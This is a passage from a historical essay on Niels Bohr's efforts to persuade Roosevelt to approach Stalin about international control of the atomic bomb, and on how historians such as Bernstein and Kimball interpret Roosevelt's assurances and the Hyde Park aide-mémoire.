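Turchetti argues that Britain's agreements with the Soviet Union and the United States also help to explain why Bohr could not persuade the leaders. In September 1942 Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to give each other information about weapons on request, and to give a reasonable explanation if they refused. After Britain signed the secret Quebec Agreement with the United States, it could not honestly explain refusing a Soviet request about atomic energy without revealing that pact. British officials proposed a three-power treaty under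 which nobody would have to explain a refusal, but the Americans turned it down. By June 1944 the British government was telling its negotiators to share as little as possible with the Russians.

The treaties probably did make officials warier of the Russians, and Cherwell was among those who wanted to give them less. But neither the aide-mémoire nor Bush's memoranda mention the agreement with Moscow, and the first step Bohr proposed required no exchange of technical information. Except for the Quebec Agreement, the treaties may have influenced the decision, but this is not documented. The September letter may also have done harm, as Oppenheimer suspected, but there is no evidence that Roosevelt had it in mind at Hyde Park.

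### Bohr's last appeal to Roosevelt

In February 1945 Roosevelt and Churchill spent a week with Stalin at Yalta and did not tell him about the bomb. They last discussed it with each other on 15 February, aboard the cruiser USS *Quincy* at Alexandria. In Kimball's account, which comes from Churchill's record, Churchill read out a proposal for Britain to develop its own bomb after the war, and Roosevelt "made no objection of any kind" and expected the first important trials in September.

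Bohr wrote another memorandum in March 1945. The project's leaders could now estimate when the bombs would be ready, and delegates were about to gather in San Francisco to found the United Nations. In the passages that Oppenheimer read out in 1964, Bohr explained that governments could begin talking without revealing secrets, simply by asking one another what their attitude would be if advances in physics, already known in outline, went far enough to "necessitate exceptional action". This was a sensible answer to the fear of leaks, and it made the first step look small.

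Bohr also said a little more about a possible Soviet refusal. He thought an understanding could "hardly fail to result" once the partners had time to consider the consequences of refusing and the advantages of common security. There is a hint of pressure in this, which is hard to reconcile with his warning in the next paragraph that a late approach might look like coercion. He still assumed that a government which thought the matter through would agree with him.

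He ended by writing that it would be fortunate if, when the public learned about the bomb, the world could also hear that the discovery had helped to create "a solid foundation for a future peaceful co-operation between nations". He wanted the agreement to come before the announcement, the reverse of the order in the suggestion that Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected at Hyde Park.

Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt ever read the memorandum. He mentioned that Roosevelt was working on a speech about the new powers of science in war when he died, but Roosevelt could have taken up that subject without Bohr's help. On 12 April, Frankfurter and Halifax were discussing the bomb and Bohr's ideas as they walked in Lafayette Park, beside the White House. Roosevelt died that hour, and Bohr's memoranda went to Stimson.

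## How historians explain Roosevelt's assurances

Historians mostly agree about what Roosevelt did after he met Bohr, but not about what Roosevelt was thinking when he encouraged him. Some believe he was sincere until Churchill changed his mind. Others believe that he misled Bohr while keeping to a settled policy of excluding the Soviet Union, that he had not yet decided anything, or that he misunderstood Bohr and came to fear a leak. More than one of these explanations can be true, since a man who was undecided in August could easily have come to fear a leak in September.

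### Did Churchill change Roosevelt's mind?

Bernstein names two historians, the British official historian Margaret Gowing and the Roosevelt biographer James MacGregor Burns, who thought that Roosevelt had been sincere and that the aide-mémoire was an about-turn. Bernstein quotes Gowing's *Britain and Atomic Energy* (1964) on the first conversation with Frankfurter, in which Roosevelt agreed that solving the problem of the bomb "might be more important than all the schemes for a world organization". That was a strong statement from a president who was planning the United Nations, though Gowing's information presumably came from Frankfurter originally. Popular accounts often follow this version. Byers, for example, cites Gowing and describes Roosevelt listening sympathetically before "Churchill prevailed".

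The order of events fits this explanation. Roosevelt encouraged Bohr, spent several days with Churchill, who had opposed the idea since March, and then signed a note rejecting it. There is also later evidence from 9 March 1945, when Roosevelt told Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, that "the time had come to tell them", meaning the Soviets, how far the work had gone. King understood him to mean that Churchill was blocking this out of concern about the commercial use of atomic energy after the war.

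Bernstein doubts that Roosevelt was being candid with King, because Churchill cared mainly about military power and the Quebec Agreement let the President limit Britain's commercial rights anyway. The second reason is weak, because the Hyde Park aide-mémoire had since promised Britain full commercial collaboration. A better reason for doubt is that Roosevelt had told Churchill on 15 February, according to Kimball, that thoughts of using atomic energy commercially had "receded". Three weeks later he apparently told King that Churchill was being obstructive for commercial reasons.

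If Churchill did change Roosevelt's mind, he persuaded him thoroughly. Nobody recorded Roosevelt arguing with him or regretting the result. Three days after signing the aide-mémoire, Roosevelt was enthusiastic about the partnership with Britain. Cherwell's presence might explain that, but no British representative was there at the end of December, when Roosevelt agreed with Stimson that it was too early to tell the Russians about the bomb. Churchill could also have reversed Roosevelt's policy only if Roosevelt had previously held a different one. Bernstein's main complaint about Gowing and Burns is that they ignored or played down how long Roosevelt had been excluding the Soviet Union.

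### Bernstein's test

Bernstein counts possibly four occasions in 1944 on which Roosevelt seemed to favour international control, three with Frankfurter and one with Bohr. He finds no evidence that Roosevelt acted to change policy as a result, or even pursued the idea with his associates. Instead, he argues, Roosevelt moved in the opposite direction. He drew closer to Britain on atomic energy in June and July, agreed in September to keep the Soviets out, and supported Churchill's demand that Bohr be watched. Bernstein concludes that Roosevelt was following "his frequent practice of genial deception".

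Martin Sherwin had published a similar interpretation in 1973. He wrote that if Roosevelt really was worried to death about what the bomb would do to relations with the Soviet Union, "he took no action to remove the potential danger".

Roosevelt's policy of keeping nuclear secrets from the Soviets predated Bohr's campaign. In December 1942 he restricted the exchange of nuclear research with Britain, even at the risk of delaying the bomb, partly because he wrongly thought a treaty obliged the British to pass American secrets to Moscow. Churchill got him to relax the restriction in the summer of 1943 by assuring him that Britain would not give the Soviets such secrets or even tell them that the research existed. Roosevelt was therefore worried about the Russians before Churchill had any chance to influence him on the matter.

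On 13 June 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would work together to control supplies of uranium and thorium, the ores that their advisers thought necessary for a bomb. Bernstein argues that this meant an Anglo-American monopoly and in effect barred the Soviet Union. The agreement is good evidence that Frankfurter's first conversation with Roosevelt had changed little. It is weaker evidence about Bohr's own influence, because he finished his memorandum three weeks later and saw Roosevelt in August. The agreement shows that Roosevelt was building a monopoly, but not how long he meant to keep it, since a government that hoped for international control might also have wanted to secure the ore first, if only to have something to bargain with.

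### What Roosevelt knew about Soviet spying

On 9 September 1943, almost a year before Roosevelt received Bohr, Stimson told the President that spies "are already getting information about vital secrets and sending them to Russia". Bohr could only guess at Soviet interest from Kapitza's letter. Kimball writes that Stalin had already learned of the British research in September 1941, and that Roosevelt did not know this.

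On 30 December 1944 Roosevelt and Stimson met with Groves, who recorded that nobody present wanted to bring Russia in, "at least at this time". The next day Roosevelt told Stimson that he was worried about how much the Russians might know. Stimson replied that they were spying but "had not yet gotten any real knowledge of it". He was troubled by the possible effect of keeping the work from them, but thought it essential not to confide in them without "a real quid pro quo". The two men briefly discussed trading information for substantial Soviet concessions, without saying which. Stimson wrote that Roosevelt "said he thought he agreed with me."

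Roosevelt's conversation with Stimson is the best evidence for Bernstein's view of Roosevelt's policy. Bohr wanted to approach Stalin early and as a friend, before any bargaining began, whereas Roosevelt and Stimson were considering what they could ask for in return for information about the bomb. But they spoke four months after Bohr's visit, so the conversation does not prove that Roosevelt had the same plan in August.

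It also seems odd to hide a project from the Soviets when they were known to be spying on it. Bernstein admits there is no direct evidence of the reason, but he suggests that Roosevelt and Stimson expected a formal announcement to bring questions and then demands to take part. While the project remained officially secret, the Soviets could not raise it without admitting to espionage. Churchill made a similar point in his memoirs, where he imagined Stalin thanking his allies for the news and asking to send an expert round the next morning (quoted in Kimball 2022, *The Atomic Bomb and the Special Relationship*). In 1944, Bohr did not adequately explain how his plan would deal with such a request.

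### Was Roosevelt saving the bomb for Stalin?

Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko share much of Bernstein's view in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), which draws on American and Soviet archives. According to Skorobogatov's review, they trace the first signs of the split with the Soviet Union to August 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the bomb secret. A review in Times Higher Education (2009) refers to their "intriguing" claim that Roosevelt intended a form of atomic diplomacy, using the bomb, or knowledge about it, to influence other states.

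Bischof (2010) reports in *The Nuclear Age* that Craig and Radchenko also hold that Churchill's advice to keep the secret prevailed over that of Roosevelt's scientific advisers. They therefore give Churchill considerable influence without portraying Roosevelt as his dupe. Bischof says they describe Roosevelt as using the bomb to press Stalin for concessions, but Roosevelt can only have been planning to, since he never mentioned the bomb to Stalin. Carew, another reviewer, complains that Craig and Radchenko sometimes substitute speculation for documents, and the complaint seems fair here. Bernstein was more careful. He thought that Roosevelt would "probably" have practised atomic diplomacy had he lived, but he called this speculative and allowed that Roosevelt might instead have traded international control for concessions in Eastern Europe.

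### What the test can miss

Bernstein's test depends on written records, and Roosevelt left very few. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Roosevelt kept no diary, sent few letters, did not record his telephone calls and seldom explained himself. When Bush once asked him whether the Secretary of the Navy should join the discussions about the bomb, Roosevelt gave him "one of his strange smiles" and said he guessed not, not now, and Bush never learned why.

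Wellerstein also points out that people who had seen Roosevelt used his agreement to lend authority to their own views. Bush repeatedly took his own ideas to the President, got his approval and then presented them as the President's, because colleagues could argue with Bush but not with Roosevelt. Frankfurter and Bohr were in a similar position in 1944. They needed Roosevelt's interest to impress London, and they had good reason to hear as much encouragement as they could.

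The evidence for Bernstein's view calls for the same caution. Stimson's diary entry for 31 December is another visitor's report that Roosevelt agreed with him, and its wording, "he thought he agreed", is not very firm. Earlier that month Roosevelt supposedly agreed to a demonstration and a warning before any attack when he spoke with Alexander Sachs, the financier who had brought him Albert Einstein's warning about the bomb in 1939. Bernstein rightly treats Sachs as unreliable. But Frankfurter, Bohr, Sachs, Stimson and King all came away with the impression that Roosevelt was on their side, though they wanted different things. Kimball recalls Eleanor Roosevelt's warning that her husband left visitors thinking he had agreed with them, often mistakenly.

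Groves recalled long afterwards that Roosevelt had asked at the 30 December meeting about using the bomb against Germany. Wellerstein found no mention of it in Stimson's diary or in Groves's own note of the meeting. Groves may have misremembered. If he was right, two careful note-takers left out a striking question from Roosevelt, and the lack of any record of him discussing Bohr's proposal is weaker evidence that he never did.

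The largest gap in the evidence is the discussion between Roosevelt and Churchill at Hyde Park, where nobody took minutes. If Roosevelt had promised only to discuss Bohr's ideas with Churchill, he kept his promise, because the aide-mémoire shows that they considered some version of those ideas. Roosevelt may have argued for them for an hour or dropped them at once. Bernstein's test shows convincingly that the talks with Frankfurter and Bohr did not change American policy, but it cannot show that Roosevelt was being deceptive, because he would have to have known on 26 August that the talks would not change it.

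### Was he undecided?

Kimball thinks that Roosevelt was putting off the decision until he had to make it. The bomb was untested and might not work, and boasting about it too soon could have weakened his position with Stalin. Telling the Russians about it while refusing to share it could have started a quarrel. Roosevelt also had many other postwar problems to settle, and Kimball describes him as "firmly rooted in the practical present".

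Kimball thinks the view that Roosevelt was the first practitioner of atomic diplomacy is too simple, because it does not fit Roosevelt's persistent efforts to convince the Soviets that they could rely on the United States. Bernstein describes a less trusting Roosevelt, who saw the alliance as a marriage of convenience and accepted Soviet control in the Balkans only because he lacked the power to prevent it. At Yalta, Roosevelt raised neither the bomb nor the loan that the Soviets wanted, and Bernstein takes this to mean that he was saving both for later.

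Kimball and Bernstein both describe a president who kept his options open by saying nothing to Stalin, but Bernstein thinks the silence had a purpose, while Kimball sees it mostly as delay. The talk of a "quid pro quo" in December supports Bernstein's interpretation. But Bernstein also reports that Roosevelt, at his last meeting with Stimson in March 1945, acknowledged that he would still have to choose between secrecy and international control. That is hard to reconcile with a settled policy, unless the policy was only meant to last for the war.

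The aide-mémoire is the main difficulty for Kimball's explanation, because a president who wanted to postpone the question did not need to sign a paper that rejected international control and promised Britain a partnership he could not end alone. Roosevelt may not have regarded the paper as binding. He does not seem to have told Stimson or Bush about it, and six months later he was discussing the choice as if he had never signed it. He may have found it as easy to agree with Churchill as with Bohr, although he put only his agreement with Churchill in writing.

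Kimball suggests that another reason for the delay may be that Roosevelt did not grasp how much the bomb would change. Conant believed that Roosevelt had "only fleeting interest in the atom". This is doubtful. Wellerstein points out that Roosevelt followed the project much more closely than his successor, Harry Truman, did. He kept up with efforts to corner the world's uranium and even helped to stop a union drive at the radiation laboratory in Berkeley. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, in their official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, *The New World* (1962), concluded that Roosevelt and Churchill both knew they were negotiating over "a technological breakthrough so revolutionary" that it mattered even more than the fighting in Europe.

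Bernstein quotes this conclusion to show that Roosevelt was not naive when he signed the Quebec Agreement, and it supports that point. But Hewlett and Anderson were writing about the diplomacy of 1943, so the passage does not show that they shared Bernstein's view that Roosevelt deceived Bohr a year later.

### Misunderstanding and the fear of a leak

Oppenheimer blamed the outcome at Hyde Park on a misunderstanding. Wellerstein puts more weight on security and thinks Roosevelt left the meeting worried mainly that Bohr would reveal the project to Moscow or someone else. The conference of 22 September supports this reading, since Roosevelt spent part of it asking whether Bohr could be trusted.

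All the direct evidence of this fear, however, dates from after Roosevelt had talked to Churchill. In his letter of 7 September, Bohr mentions that Roosevelt wished to see him again, which Roosevelt would have been less likely to tell a man he already suspected. Bernstein thinks the decision to watch Bohr was made mainly at Churchill's urging. Roosevelt had long insisted on secrecy, so some of the worry may still have been his own, but Churchill probably made it much worse.

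Roosevelt probably did not share Bush's belief that Bohr wanted joint American and British control of the bomb. That belief would have allowed him to agree with Bohr honestly in August and sign the aide-mémoire in September without seeing any contradiction. But he had received Bohr's memorandum and Frankfurter's summary of it, and the aide-mémoire expressly rejects an "international agreement", so he understood at least that Bohr was proposing one.

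Fear of a leak explains the treatment of Bohr better than it explains the policy. It cannot explain the agreement on uranium and thorium, which came before the meeting, or the December conversations with Stimson, where the concerns were Soviet spies and what to get in return for sharing information.

### Could an approach to Stalin have worked?

Even a wholly sincere Roosevelt might have failed with Stalin. Oppenheimer doubted Stalin too, but in the talk edited by Meade he explained how Bohr thought an early offer might change the situation. Bohr once jokingly called this "another experimental arrangement". In quantum physics, as Bohr taught it, how an object behaves depends partly on the apparatus used to observe it. By analogy, Stalin's conduct towards allies who kept secrets from him could not show how he would treat allies who confided in him. The argument is clever, but one weakness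 is that nothing Stalin had done could count against it.

Oppenheimer also thought that an approach to Stalin would have done the Americans good whatever the reply, because it might have freed them from a "rather sleazy sense of omnipotence" and from their delusions about secrecy.

*Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), by the historian David Holloway, provides some of the best evidence about the Soviet side. According to a summary of his findings by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Stalin, his foreign minister Molotov and his secret police chief Beria were well informed about the Manhattan Project by 1945. Stimson had therefore underestimated what the spies had learned. Yet the Soviet leaders felt no urgency about their own programme, even when the Americans were about to test a bomb. An essay in The New York Review of Books also dates the drastic change in the Soviet effort to the summer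 of 1945. Until then, Soviet physicists had worked slowly, with very little uranium and too few working accelerators.

This helps Bohr's case in one way, because in 1944 Stalin had not yet committed huge resources to a bomb and so had less to give up. But it also suggests a risk that Bohr did not discuss. Stalin had the spies' reports and was not hurrying. A personal message from the President that the bomb was real, and important enough to need a new kind of agreement between states, might have convinced him where the reports had not. He could then have started his crash programme a year earlier.

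After Hiroshima, the prospects for international control were poor. Holloway said in an interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin and the leadership saw the attack as directed against the Soviet Union. According to Bischof's summary of Craig and Radchenko's account, Stalin made the bomb his "problem No. 1" and feigned a "semblance of cooperation" on international control, knowing that he could block it with his veto in the United Nations. Oppenheimer recalled that when the Americans finally raised the subject in Moscow in late 1945, the Russians were much less eager to discuss it than the Americans were. The Russians agreed to set up a commission and said nothing more.

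Bohr's defenders can answer that he had predicted trouble if the Americans waited until they had the bomb. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, was not a fair test of his idea either. It would have required inspections throughout Soviet territory and ended the Soviet veto on atomic matters, and Craig and Radchenko believe that it "was never meant to be a serious proposal". But they also identify an obstacle that did not depend on timing. International control would have required both governments to let an outside body take charge of their weapons and intervene in their affairs. According to Skorobogatov, Craig and Radchenko put the chance of this at "slim to none". Bohr's open world would have required at least as much openness from Stalin, whose worldview they judged "fundamentally incompatible" with Roosevelt's, according to Bischof.

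Stalin is therefore very unlikely to have accepted full international control in 1944. A private conversation might still have made him less suspicious, because he knew that his allies were hiding the bomb from him and would have seen them stop doing so. No Soviet document could prove this, because nobody made Stalin such an offer. Conquest notes in *The Project* that Holloway called his own analysis of Stalin's nuclear policy "incomplete and provisional".
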